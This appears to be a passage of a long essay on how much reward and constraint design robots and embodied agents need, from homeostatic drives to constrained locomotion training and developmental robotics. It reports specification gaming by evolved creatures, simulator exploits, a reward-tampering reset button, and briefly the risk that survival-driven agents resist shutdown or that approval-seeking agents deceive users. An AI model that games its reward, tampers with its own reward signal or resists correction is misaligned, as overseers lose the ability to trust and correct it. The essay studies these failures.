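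The selfish possessors let their partners starve even though this ended the episode for them as well. A possessor with high energy is already at its lowest possible drive, so it can't earn a positive total reward by living longer. If the program counts no reward after an episode ends, as is usual, the possessor has no reason to keep its partner alive.

The added term takes little information to specify. Low energy raises an agent's drive by about 2.9. An agent that passes food to a hungry partner therefore gains 2.9 times the weight on the partner's drive, with a 10% risk of losing 2.9. In a one-step lookahead, any weight above about 0.1 favors sharing, so choosing 0.5 takes almost no selection bits. But someone had to add the term, and it is a reward for caring about the partner.

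The agents could learn to recognize need by themselves. In a further experiment, the possessor saw only the partner's "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from the partner's energy. Both agents had the same network, so the possessor could learn what expressions mean by comparing its own expressions with its own energy. In a small grid world, pairs that used this method survived between about 2,100 and 2,800 steps on average if the drives were coupled, and about 350 if they weren't. Because the agents had similar bodies, the designer didn't have to specify how to read the partner. A robot reading a human's needs this way wouldn't have that advantage.

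Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, they argue that agents that can be damaged and die will tend to develop care for others, because others can help them keep their options open in the long run. They cite the food-sharing result as support, but it fits their argument poorly, because all of Yoshida and Man's agents were vulnerable and only those with coupled drives shared food.

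In another of Yoshida and Man's environments, either agent could have an accident and then need the other to bring it food, so even a selfish agent could benefit from keeping its partner alive. The selfish agents still didn't learn to help, possibly because their horizon was too short. A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, and the chance of having an accident in that time was only about 5%. A longer horizon might produce more cooperation, but the designer has to choose it.

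### Deriving the setpoints instead of choosing them

If setpoints and scales came from some fact about the agent, nobody would have to pick them. Survival is the obvious candidate. An agent survives many steps only if it survives each one, so the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add up, just as rewards do. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, therefore uses

rₜ = log P(alive at the next step | current state)

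as the reward, and proves that maximizing its expected sum raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the chance of surviving every step. The best internal state is then whichever one makes survival most likely, and the scales follow from how quickly survival falls on either side. This would settle the example of the hungry and thirsty agent, because a lack of energy and a lack of water would both count by how much they raise the risk of death.

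In the experiment, however, Yoshida wrote the survival curve by hand. The agent lives in a grid of nine squares with one food object and one poisonous object, and its chance of surviving a step at battery level E is

exp(−(E − 60)²/1000)

The logarithm of this is −(E − 60)²/1000, which is a squared drive with a setpoint of 60. At a full charge of 100, the agent has only a 20% chance of surviving the next step, which isn't true of any normal battery. Eating poison halves the chance of survival, as does being 26 points away from the setpoint. The trained agents kept their batteries near 60 and avoided the poison, but Yoshida had chosen the numbers that led them to do so.

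An engineer could measure the curve instead. According to a 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, Hulme, Morville and Gutkin argued in 2019 that the drive function's properties are compatible with survival curves from ecology. For a robot, the engineer could run motors at different temperatures and record how soon they fail. The setpoint and scale would then come from data, which removes two arbitrary choices but adds a lot of testing. The engineer would also have to decide what counts as death, since a robot with an empty battery works again once recharged.

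Keramati and Gutkin suggest that, in animals, evolution determines the setpoints and exponents. They propose that a species ends up with a typical distribution of internal states, in which a state with drive D has a probability proportional to e^(−D), so high-drive states are improbable. An animal's setpoint may also be the level at which opposing processes in the body balance, as the temperature of a heated room settles where heat loss equals heat supply. In that case, the setpoint needn't be stored anywhere.

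A new robot cannot inherit setpoints from ancestors. A designer could evolve them in simulation but would have to choose how to score the candidates, as with evolved bodies. If the score is survival, the evolved setpoints will be good for surviving in the simulated environment. If the score is usefulness to people, the designer must still write a reward function.

A more radical approach does without setpoints. Under the maximum occupancy principle, which Christov-Moore and colleagues summarize, an agent tries to make its future sequence of actions and states as varied as possible, as measured by entropy. An agent that always chooses at random among four actions gets 2 bits per step from its actions alone, or 200 bits in total with a discount factor of 0.99. Death is an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, so the agent gets no entropy from then on. Staying alive is therefore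 worth a great deal, unlike in the homeostatic case. Simulated agents of this kind went straight to food when their energy was low and behaved more variably the rest of the time.

The designer still chooses which states count as death, which actions exist, and how much weight to give variety in actions relative to variety in states. Giving the agent two buttons that do the same thing raises the entropy of its actions, so the list of actions also implicitly affects how much action variety counts. In one simulation, an agent gave up some of its own freedom to let a pet move around more. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that the agent had no explicit objective to help. But it did this when the pet's states were among those it took into account, and including them has much the same effect as the coupling term in the food-sharing experiment.

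### Whether survival is what the user wants

Survival-based rewards can replace some of what a robot's owner would otherwise have to specify, such as penalties for overheating or for running out of power far from the charger. The owner still has to specify a task such as cleaning the kitchen, because a robot can stay charged and cool without doing it.

Designers can add the task back. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, gives each internal variable a preferred range and a weight, and combines them with a separate task reward:

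r = r_task − λ × (cost of leaving the preferred ranges)

The designer now has to specify the task reward, the ranges, the weights and λ. Candia-Rivera suggests that this arrangement may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal damage, but whether it does depends on the values chosen. If λ is 2, an internal penalty of 4 subtracts 8 from the total reward, so a task worth 10 is still worth doing. Only a penalty that grows very steeply near the limits would prevent this.

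Alternatively, the owner could make the robot's survival depend on its work, for example by switching on the charger only when the kitchen is clean. Gordon Pask did something similar by supplying energy only to circuits that responded to sound. The robot's reward formula would then contain only bodily needs, but the owner would still have to define a clean kitchen in the rule for the charger, and a capable robot might find another way to charge.

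In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton propose more broadly that agents learn from grounded rewards, which are signals measured in the environment, instead of from people's judgments of their answers. Their examples include hunger, energy consumption, profit and exam results. If a user asked for help getting fit, the system would build a reward from signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the user's feedback would adjust how it combines them. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback can guide a lot of learning this way.

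A fitness agent of this kind is coupled to its user's body much as the possessor is coupled to its partner. Someone or something must likewise decide what heart rate to aim for and how many steps make up for an hour of lost sleep. Learning these numbers from feedback could save the designer a lot of work, but it makes the user's feedback the real objective.

In a reply titled *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes argues that the rewards Silver and Sutton describe would produce agents that care about people only as a means to the reward. A sufficiently capable agent that learns from a user's approval could win that approval by deceiving or pressuring the user. People mostly don't treat each other this way, and Byrnes thinks this is partly because the brain's reward function includes social instincts, which nobody yet knows how to write down.

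The food-sharing experiment supports Byrnes on one point, because a signal about the partner's needs had no effect until the researchers made it part of the agent's drive. It also suggests that a coupling term can be very simple when the partner's needs are a single energy level that the agent can observe or infer. Human interests are much harder to measure, and a person who eats and sleeps well may still not be getting what they want. Silver and Sutton's feedback loop is meant to correct for such gaps. It could work for agents too weak to manipulate their users, but Byrnes is worried about agents that are capable of it.

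An agent's own survival may also conflict with what its user wants. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being switched off or corrected, though they suspect that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. How much an agent loses when it is switched off depends on its reward formula. If shutdown ends the reward, an agent with the homeostatic reward loses at most its current drive, and nothing if it is at its setpoint, whereas an agent that maximizes the variety of its future loses all the reward it could still have earned.

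## Physical limits as safeguards and as loopholes

A body can rule out behavior that a reward can only discourage. McGeer's passive walker can't climb a hill, so nobody needs a penalty for climbing. Or suppose a 4.8-kilogram robot could store only 60 joules of energy. Raising it by h meters takes 4.8 × 9.8 × h joules, so it could never lift itself more than about 1.3 meters. That limit holds for every policy, including those the designer never thought of. A penalty on height can't guarantee this, because its effect depends on the size of the penalty, the other reward terms and how well training goes.

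A real body also can't exploit errors in a simulator, as Escontrela and colleagues' foot-vibrating robot did.

Most walking robots learn in simulation, where a physical limit exists only if someone programs it. A simulator can enforce maximum torques and joint ranges directly, as *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) points out, but not limits on the force between a foot and the ground. A simulated robot can therefore stamp hard enough to damage a real robot without being damaged itself.

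### Limits in place of weights

Constraint-based training lets an engineer state such limits separately from the reward. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep certain quantities, such as the average speed of foot slip, below set values. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used this method to train seven simulated robots weighing between 11 and 135 kilograms. Their reward has only three terms, for following commands, using little torque and moving smoothly, and eleven constraints specify the other requirements. For example, the joints may be outside their permitted speed range at most 2.5% of the time, and on most of the robots the feet may slip at no more than 0.2 meters per second on average.

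For each constraint, the algorithm adds this term to the objective:

log(limit − cost)/t

The push away from the limit is 1/(t × remaining room), so it grows 100 times stronger when the remaining room shrinks to a hundredth of its size. In effect, the algorithm calculates a weight for each constraint as training proceeds. The engineer chooses a single t for all the constraints, and Kim and colleagues used the same value for every robot. An untrained robot breaks most of its limits, so the algorithm starts with looser limits and tightens them as the robot improves.

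To show what this saves, they describe an engineer correcting three faults in a robot learning to trot. With rewards alone, the engineer has to guess a weight for each fault, train the robot, look at the result and guess again.

| Fault | Weights tried, in order | Limit that worked the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Parts other than the feet touch something | 1; 100; 10,000 | 2.5% of the time |
| The feet slip | 1; 100; 10,000; 1,000 | 0.1 meters per second |
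| The footfalls don't match a trot | 100; 10,000 | 2.5% of the time |

That makes nine rounds of training with weights and three with limits. The robot trained with limits also kept to its target speed slightly better. But the researchers devised this scenario to illustrate their method, and they didn't time anyone doing the work.

Kim and colleagues' comparison between robots is better evidence. They tuned a conventional reward with 12 terms for a robot called Raibo, then used it on Anymal C, which is about twice as heavy and has different legs. Anymal C followed commands poorly and moved its hips far from their normal position. The version with constraints transferred well without retuning. Kim and colleagues changed only the reward weight for torque across all seven robots.

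But they also changed several limits. They required 5 centimeters of foot clearance for the smallest robots and 15 for the humanoid Atlas, and they set the range of Atlas's hips by hand after watching videos of it. The torque and joint speed limits came automatically from the files that describe each robot.

This design has three weights and eleven limits, or 14 numbers, so it is no shorter than a reward with 12 weights. It saves search and labor, because a distance in centimeters is easier to choose than a weight whose effect depends on all the others. Some of the constraints aren't physical limits. One prescribes when each foot should be on the ground, which specifies a trot as directly as a reward term would. Fu and colleagues' robot, by contrast, had to find its own gait by saving energy.

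### How firmly training enforces a limit

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, found a simpler way to enforce limits, which takes only a few extra lines of code. The name stands for "Constraints as Terminations". Whenever the robot breaks a limit, the program multiplies its current and future rewards by 1 − δ, where

δ = p × (size of the violation)/(largest recent violation)

and p is the maximum penalty for that limit. If the robot breaks several limits at once, only the largest δ counts. Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-meters, the robot applies 3.5, the largest recent violation is 1 and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125, and the robot loses an eighth of its reward from that point on. If it continues for ten steps, or a fifth of a second, only about 26% is left. As the robot improves, the largest recent violation shrinks, so an error of the same size costs more.

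The researchers tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motors shouldn't exceed 3 newton-meters of torque. They set more than 60 limits, counting each joint and foot separately. The real robot got over stairs, a slope and a 24-centimeter platform in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Another version also made speed a limit, requiring the robot to stay within 0.2 meters per second of the commanded speed. Success rose to 91%, but torque violations rose to 1.7%.

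These limits are therefore much weaker than the ones a body imposes. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits with p below 1 as strong preferences, since a policy will break one slightly if the extra reward is worth it. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) makes the more general point that reinforcement learning can't guarantee a robot will stay within its physical limits, during training or afterward.

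When Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for every limit, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit and so never earns any reward. They kept p at 1 only for collisions and hard footfalls. They also had to decide where each limit applies. The body has to stay nearly level on flat ground, but a robot can't climb a platform without tilting. When they applied limits of this kind everywhere, success fell to 34%.

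Energy limits have helped on a real humanoid. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a robot 70 centimeters tall that weighs 4.8 kilograms. They first tried nine weights for an energy penalty. Small weights saved little energy, large ones made the robot fall, and none in between gave a good balance. They then replaced the penalty with a limit of 60 joules for 24 seconds of slow walking. The new policy used less than half as much energy as one trained with the penalty.

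Nothing in BRUCE's body prevents it from using 61 joules, so the researchers had to choose the limit. They searched for it, which took about four hours each time, and set it higher for faster walking. Twelve other reward terms remained. When they tried to turn more of the reward terms into limits, as others had done for four-legged robots, training became unstable. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) still calls constrained training on humanoid hardware an open challenge.

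A badly designed limit can reward the robot for breaking it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues noticed this while adapting CaT for a four-legged robot with an arm, trained in a simulation of the Moon. CaT multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, which shrinks penalties as well as rewards. Suppose a step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. Breaking a limit with δ at 0.25 raises the total to −1.5. If δ is 1, the total rises to zero and all later losses are canceled too. Fu and colleagues added a bonus for staying upright because of the same problem.

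The robot gains reward by breaking the limit only when penalties outweigh the rest of the reward. If the power penalty were 0.4, the same violation would reduce the step's total from 0.6 to 0.45. Chane-Sane and colleagues assumed positive rewards, and their method is sound under that assumption, but engineers routinely add penalties. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore rewrote every penalty as a positive reward for using little power or moving smoothly. They found the problem by analyzing the formula and don't report a robot that exploited it.

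### Evolved exploits of physics

Automated searches have exploited physics in many other ways. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs, circuits and robots. The best known is about the simulated creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994. Sims scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds and hoped they would evolve legs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to go farther.

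When a rigid tower of height h topples, its middle moves sideways by about h/2. Over ten seconds that is an average speed of h/20 per second, so a creature could raise its score just by being taller. Sims fixed this by letting the creatures settle before measuring their speed.

Peter Krcah had similar trouble evolving creatures that jump. When he scored creatures by the greatest height their center of gravity reached, some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high their initially lowest block rose above the ground, and evolution produced a heavy head on a long pole, which tipped over and swung its foot into the air.

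The simulated gravity in these cases worked correctly, and a real tower would have fallen over too. A real body would have prevented a different group of exploits, which relied on errors in the simulation. Sims's simulator calculated motion in small time steps, which was accurate enough at ordinary speeds. Some swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors built up and pushed them through the water. In later work by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced tiny creatures that sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them back out hard enough to move them along.

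Taking away an ability often fails to rule out the behavior that seems to depend on it:

- Researchers stopped a robot arm's gripper from opening, expecting that the arm could then only push a box around. The search found a way to hit the box so that it forced the gripper open and ended up in its grasp.
- A simulated arm had a disabled main motor because of a bug. It still reached its targets by whipping its elbow around until the whole robot turned.
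- A search for ways to walk with damaged legs included the case where no foot ever touches the ground. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

The elbow-walking robot obeyed a limit stated in clear physical units and walked anyway. This pleased the researchers, who wanted many ways to walk, but a designer who had set the limit to keep the robot still would have been disappointed.

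Real physics can also supply a solution that nobody intended. Adrian Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip until, after 5,000 generations, it could perfectly tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. Lehman and colleagues recount that when Thompson disabled parts of the chip that weren't connected to the main circuit, the chip performed worse. The circuit apparently used subtle electromagnetic effects between its parts. It also depended on quirks of that particular chip and worked only at the laboratory's temperature. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that they had tried to evolve a circuit that produced its own oscillations, but got one that worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

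Thompson's chip illustrates the reduction claim well, because its physics produced part of its behavior without anyone specifying it. But like the Swiss robots, which need the right cubes and floor, the chip depends on particular physical conditions. Anyone who wanted to sell the circuit would have to control the temperature or repeat the search with several chips at several temperatures. Either would bring back some of the specification work that the physics had made unnecessary.

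Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such exploits happen. Many of the cases are also decades old, but the 2026 humanoids that earned a benchmark's reward by hopping backward or rocking in place show that scores for simulated movement can still be exploited.

### An agent that resets its own needs

Exploits like these satisfy a score in an unintended way without interfering with the scoring. Reward tampering, also called wireheading, interferes with the process that produces the reward. For example, a robot penalized for overheating might press its thermometer against something cold. An agent might seem to gain little by tampering with a reward based on bodily needs, because it can't be more than fully fed. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether such a bound protects the reward.

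The agents acted in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor they had to use a key to reach a ball. Finishing earned a task reward of up to 1, and finishing sooner earned more. The agents also had three needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, which started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the agents earned reward for reducing it. These rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no policy can earn more than 0.75 from its needs in an episode.

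Metoyer then gave some agents an action that set all three needs to zero. The first press could earn the whole 0.75, but later presses could earn almost nothing. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, the drive 20 steps later is only 3 × (20/160)², or about 0.05, and pressing again would only recover the reward the agent lost while its needs were growing.

A perfect agent would press the button once or twice and then finish the task. On 200 sampled layouts of each world, the best such route always earned at least 1.46 after discounting, while an episode in which the agent didn't finish could earn at most 0.75. Yet the agents hardly ever learned to finish. The learning algorithm, PPO, can rescale, within each batch, its estimates of how good each action was, and Metoyer tried DoorKey with and without this normalization.

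| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved with the reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, the agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. When the reset was available, they chose among their seven actions almost at random. They used the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% expected by chance, so it would be misleading to call them addicted to it. In DoorKey, they usually picked up the key but rarely opened the door. Their needs still stayed low, and they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum reward that needs could provide.

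Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments didn't test, is that random behavior already earned nearly all the reward available from relieving the needs. An agent that picks actions at random presses the button about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, so the rare reward for reaching the goal may have had little influence among so many small rewards for relief.

Agents with resettable needs did worse than agents with no needs. With normalization on, agents that had only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Needs without a reset button raised this to 20 of 20 at the slower growth rate, but mainly because two of the three needs pointed to the key and the door. The designer had in effect written hints for the task. Needs that grew back helped no more than needs that didn't.

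Even without the button, some agents in DoorKey kept picking up and dropping the key when the needs grew quickly. At a growth of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 ended up doing this, although it earned them far less than solving the task. No agent did it at 1/160, and turning normalization off prevented it at the rates Metoyer tried. The behavior never lasted in KeyCorridor.

The agents solved the task again when each press carried a large enough penalty. With penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, they solved DoorKey in 1, 3, 20 and 20 of 20 runs. Metoyer had expected the penalty of 0.1 to fail. It may have worked because 91 random presses would lose the agent 9.1 in reward, far more than it could earn from the task and the needs together. At a penalty of 0.01, the same presses would lose it only 0.91. The agents still learned more slowly with the 0.1 penalty than without the button.

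These small experiments used two grid worlds and one learning algorithm, whose settings Metoyer hardly varied. Metoyer tested the penalty in only one version of DoorKey, and didn't work out that solving the task earns more reward until after the experiments had finished. The results didn't support 9 of the 23 hypotheses that Metoyer registered in advance. But the main effect is very large and appeared in both worlds. It shows that a standard algorithm can fail to learn from a reward even when the best policy under that reward does the task.

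### When a limit saves work and when it needs defending

A motor's maximum torque reduces the work of specification because it limits every policy the robot might run. If the designer needed a motor anyway, the limit adds no specification work. If the designer chose a weak motor to make the robot safer, that choice is also specification, but a single number replaces a reward term that would have needed tuning and might have failed.

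Limits that a training program enforces save less specification work than physical limits do, because someone has to choose each one and the finished policy may still break it. They reduce the work if the right value is easier to find than a reward weight, for example when it comes from a data sheet. A limit on foot clearance or gait still requires someone to decide how the robot should move.

A physical limit adds work when the design depends on the agent not getting around it. A designer who relies on a disabled gripper has to consider every other way the robot could hold a box. A designer who relies on a robot's needs to guide it has to protect the sensors that measure those needs. Having a body makes this harder because the robot may be able to reach those sensors.

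A defense against a loophole can be very short. Sims only had to let the creatures settle first, and Metoyer's penalty worked at both 0.1 and 1, so choosing its value takes few selection bits. Most of the effort goes into finding what to defend against. Metoyer had built the reset button and knew exactly which action to penalize, whereas Sims and Krcah learned about their loopholes by watching creatures that had already found them. If a robot's loophole could do damage, the designer has to find it before the robot does, and has no reliable way to tell when the search is complete.

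## What developmental robots and infants start with

A designer who writes a separate reward for every skill has to check each reward for loopholes. Developmental robotics aims to build robots that acquire skills in stages, as infants do, without a reward for each skill. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, argue that a robot that keeps learning throughout its life would otherwise need thousands of reward functions. It would also need easier versions of each task to practice on, and people are often wrong about what a robot will find easy.

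In the Playground Experiment, researchers put a robot dog on a baby's play mat with some toys and rewarded it only for learning progress, the rate at which its predictions improved. The dog learned to bite one toy and hit another, although its reward was not defined in terms of toys. Whether this reduced the work of specifying its behavior depends on what else the researchers supplied.

### How learning progress works

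The robot predicts what its sensors will register after each action, then measures the squared error of that prediction. Some earlier systems rewarded large errors, which drew robots to whatever they couldn't predict. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot that keeps running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce.

Rewarding a drop in prediction error avoids this, since predictions of the bounce never get much better. But a robot could then earn reward by switching from a hard activity to an easy one, because its average error would drop without any learning. The program therefore has to compare errors only between similar situations.

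It does this by dividing all combinations of sensor readings and actions into regions. At the start there is only one region. When a region contains too many experiences (250 in the paper's examples), the program cuts it in two at some value of one variable. It chooses the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors, and the reward is

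progress = (mean error 15 predictions ago) − (mean error now)

where each mean covers about 25 predictions made in that region. If the mean error falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the progress is 0.10. A region of pure noise might stay at 0.30 and a fully learned one at 0.01, and both give a progress of zero. The robot usually picks the action whose region has recently shown the most progress, and sometimes acts at random.

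Oudeyer and colleagues first tried this on a simulated robot with two wheels, which had to predict its distance from a toy. Sounds in one range of frequencies made the toy move randomly. Sounds in another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always zero. The remaining sounds made it stop, and the distance then depended on how the robot drove. The robot first concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, then moved on to those that made it stop, and rarely made the sounds that moved it randomly. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict its distance from the stopped toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

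The physical robot, a Sony AIBO dog, took nearly a day per experiment. In the run the researchers describe in detail, it first acted at random, then spent a while just moving its head. Next it bit, and later hit out, in all directions without aiming at anything. It then looked around one of the toys, learned to bite the toy it could bite, and finally learned to hit the other one.

To see how typical this was, the researchers recorded several thousand of the dog's actions, used them to build a model of the play mat, and ran the learning program in that model 200 times. In 34% of runs, the simulated dog went through the full sequence, in which looking came first and aimless biting and hitting came before aimed biting and hitting. It reached a period of regular successful biting in every run, and of successful hitting in 78%.

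### What the robot dog started with

The researchers supplied at least the following:

- Three movements: turning the head, crouching to bite, and hitting with a leg. The dog chose five numbers, such as the angle and strength of a hit, and a lower-level program moved the motors. It couldn't walk.
- Three yes-or-no sensors: whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The toys had black-and-white tags so that the camera could find them easily.
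- Toys within reach, including one that it could bite and one that would swing when hit.
- A scene that reset itself. The dog waited for everything to stop moving before it acted again, so it never had to plan more than one step ahead.
- The learning program, including the formula for progress, the rule for splitting regions, the lengths of the averages and the share of random actions.

This list probably explains much of the order in which the behaviors appeared. Looking takes two numbers, biting three and hitting four, and the dog usually concentrated on them in that order. Whoever decided how many numbers each movement needed had a large influence on the order, although nobody programmed it.

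The rewards the researchers avoided writing would also have been short. With a sensor that turns on when something is in the dog's mouth, a reward for biting takes one line. For two skills, the learning program is much longer than the rewards it replaced. It could save work for a robot with thousands of things to learn, but the designer no longer chooses what the robot learns. In 22% of the simulated runs, the dog did not learn to hit toys.

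The search for a general reward of this kind is still going on. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from September 2026, compares several intrinsic rewards, meaning rewards that an agent can compute from its own observations alone. One is based on empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its next state:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

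Empowerment is the largest number of bits that the choice of action A can carry about the next state S′. In the middle of a grid, an agent that can move in four directions can reach four different cells, so its empowerment is log₂4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it in place, so there are only three outcomes and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. Unlike the entropy of an agent's actions, empowerment doesn't rise when a designer adds an action that duplicates an existing one.

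But Belikov notes that an agent seeking many reachable states could stay in a small area that offers a lot of them. For example, a household robot that could set ten light switches to any combination in one step would have 10 bits of empowerment in front of them, and might never leave. Belikov argues that intrinsic rewards have characteristic failures like this, that combining rewards may help, and that the environment may have to prevent the remaining failures. One proposed experiment limits resources so that an agent can't repeat the same behavior forever. Belikov hasn't reported results yet. If it works, somebody will still have to decide how scarce to make the resources, which replaces a choice about the reward with one about the training setup.

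### One rule in several bodies

Der and Martius (2015), in *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, don't use a reward at all. Their simulated robots have a very simple controller in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. All the weights start at zero. A single rule then changes them while the robot moves:

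τ × (rate of change of Cᵢⱼ) = uᵢ × vⱼ − Cᵢⱼ

Cᵢⱼ is the weight from sensor j to motor i, vⱼ is how fast that sensor's reading is changing, and τ sets the time scale. The last term makes old weights fade. uᵢ is the change in motor command that would account for what the sensors registered a moment later, according to a simple model of how commands affect sensors. If the body moves exactly as commanded, uᵢ is just the change in the command, but if the floor pushes back against an arm, uᵢ also includes the effect of that push, so the surroundings help to set the weights.

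Der and Martius dropped a humanoid with 18 motorized joints onto the floor. The impact produced small movements, which grew into a long series of different patterns and eventually into crawling, mostly forward. With weaker arms, it crawled closer to the ground. When they sat the humanoid on a stool with its hands attached to the cranks of a wheel, it began turning the wheel, but only if the wheel was heavy enough to push back noticeably. Two humanoids holding one crank each ended up turning the wheel together.

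These results are among the best evidence for the reduction claim. With one sensor for each of its 18 joints, the humanoid has 324 weights, and nobody had to choose any of them. If each motor could take only five values, 50 times per second, a one-second movement would have 5⁹⁰⁰ possible versions, and specifying one would take about 2,090 bits. The rule fits on one line, and the same rule produces a different coordinated movement when the body or its surroundings change.

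The designer still has to choose a few settings. The overall strength of the weights has to be in a range where movements neither die out nor become chaotic. The designer also decides whether to scale all the weights together or separately for each motor. When they were scaled together, the humanoid at the wheel moved only its arms, because they happened to start moving more strongly than its legs.

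But coordinated movement isn't always useful. Der and Martius also used the rule on a six-legged robot, which in most experiments swayed or jumped on the spot. This robot is nearly symmetrical, so nothing in its body favors walking in either direction, whereas the humanoid's lower legs make it harder to crawl backward than forward. To make the six-legged robot walk, the researchers added delayed readings from 12 joint sensors and edited the model that relates sensors to commands. In one version, they linked successive legs on each side to make them move in opposite directions.

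The robot then developed several gaits, including the tripod gait of insects. The edits that linked the legs were only four negative entries in a table of 540, and choosing which four takes at most about 32 bits. That is much less than specifying a controller would take, but the entries describe how the legs should move relative to one another, which is part of what a designer would otherwise put in a gait reward.

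A designer can also let the rule produce various movements and then choose one. Der and Martius saved the weights at different moments and found that the fixed weights could reproduce the behaviors later. Choosing one of five saved gaits takes only 2.3 bits, if one of them is good enough.

Later researchers reintroduced a reward to get a particular behavior reliably. *DEP-RL* (2022) reports that even in simple systems, small disturbances can determine which behavior the rule settles into. Its method combines the rule, which helps a complicated body explore, with a policy that learns from a reward, which determines what the robot should achieve. The policy's actions also push the robot out of repetitive movements, as a human operator had done in earlier work.

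### Why moving makes learning easier

A body can also make learning easier by changing the data a robot learns from. Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, point out that the same object produces very different sensor readings from different distances and angles. A robot that receives these readings passively has to discover what they have in common. If it moves suitably, that regularity can appear directly in its data, which Pfeifer and Scheier argue makes the learning problem easier by orders of magnitude.

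Suppose a robot has to distinguish drums with a radius of 10 centimeters from drums with a radius of 20. It can learn almost nothing from a single distance reading. But if it circles each drum at 10 centimeters per second, keeping 5 centimeters away, it turns at 10/15, or 0.67 radians per second, around the small drum and at 10/25, or 0.4, around the large one. It can then tell the drums apart by its turning rate alone, which it can measure from its own wheels. The designer still had to supply the reflex for circling objects and put a sensor in the right place. Pfeifer and Scheier describe how sensitive behavior can be to sensor placement. When the robots that heap Styrofoam cubes have their sensors at the front instead, they mostly avoid the cubes.

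Infants produce a lot of such data before they can do anything useful with it. For *Open-ended movements structure sensorimotor information in early human development* (2022), Kanazawa, Yamada and colleagues recorded 12 newborns and 10 three-month-olds moving freely for 60 seconds each. The researchers fed the movements into a computer model of an infant's muscles and skeleton to estimate the activity of 144 muscles and the sensory feedback from each, 288 signals in total. They then tested which signals helped to predict others.

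The signals fell into 22 groups, mostly of muscles around the same joints on both sides of the body. There are 82,944 ordered pairs of signals, counting each signal with itself, but only 484 pairs of groups, so a learner that could use the groups would have far fewer relationships to discover. This fits Pfeifer and Scheier's argument. But some of the grouping is probably built into the method, because muscles that cross the same joint in a model will stretch and shorten together however the baby moves.

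The groups' interactions also changed over time, and the researchers sorted them into 12 recurring states. Three-month-olds moved between states more often than newborns did and had more sequences of states in common. For sequences of three states, the measured rate of repetition across babies was between 0.20 and 0.27 in three-month-olds and between 0.02 and 0.09 in newborns.

Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that free movement organizes the infant's sensorimotor system without any explicit goal. Their data are consistent with this but can't establish it, because they compared different babies at the two ages, and the older ones had three more months of both brain growth and practice. In a University of Tokyo press release, Kanazawa says the next step is to study the effect on later walking and reaching. Preventing movement is a more direct test. According to *Early movement restriction leads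 to maladaptive plasticity in the sensorimotor cortex*, swaddling, which restricts babies' limbs, appears to delay several motor skills, though very few studies have examined early disuse without brain damage.

### Robots whose bodies grow

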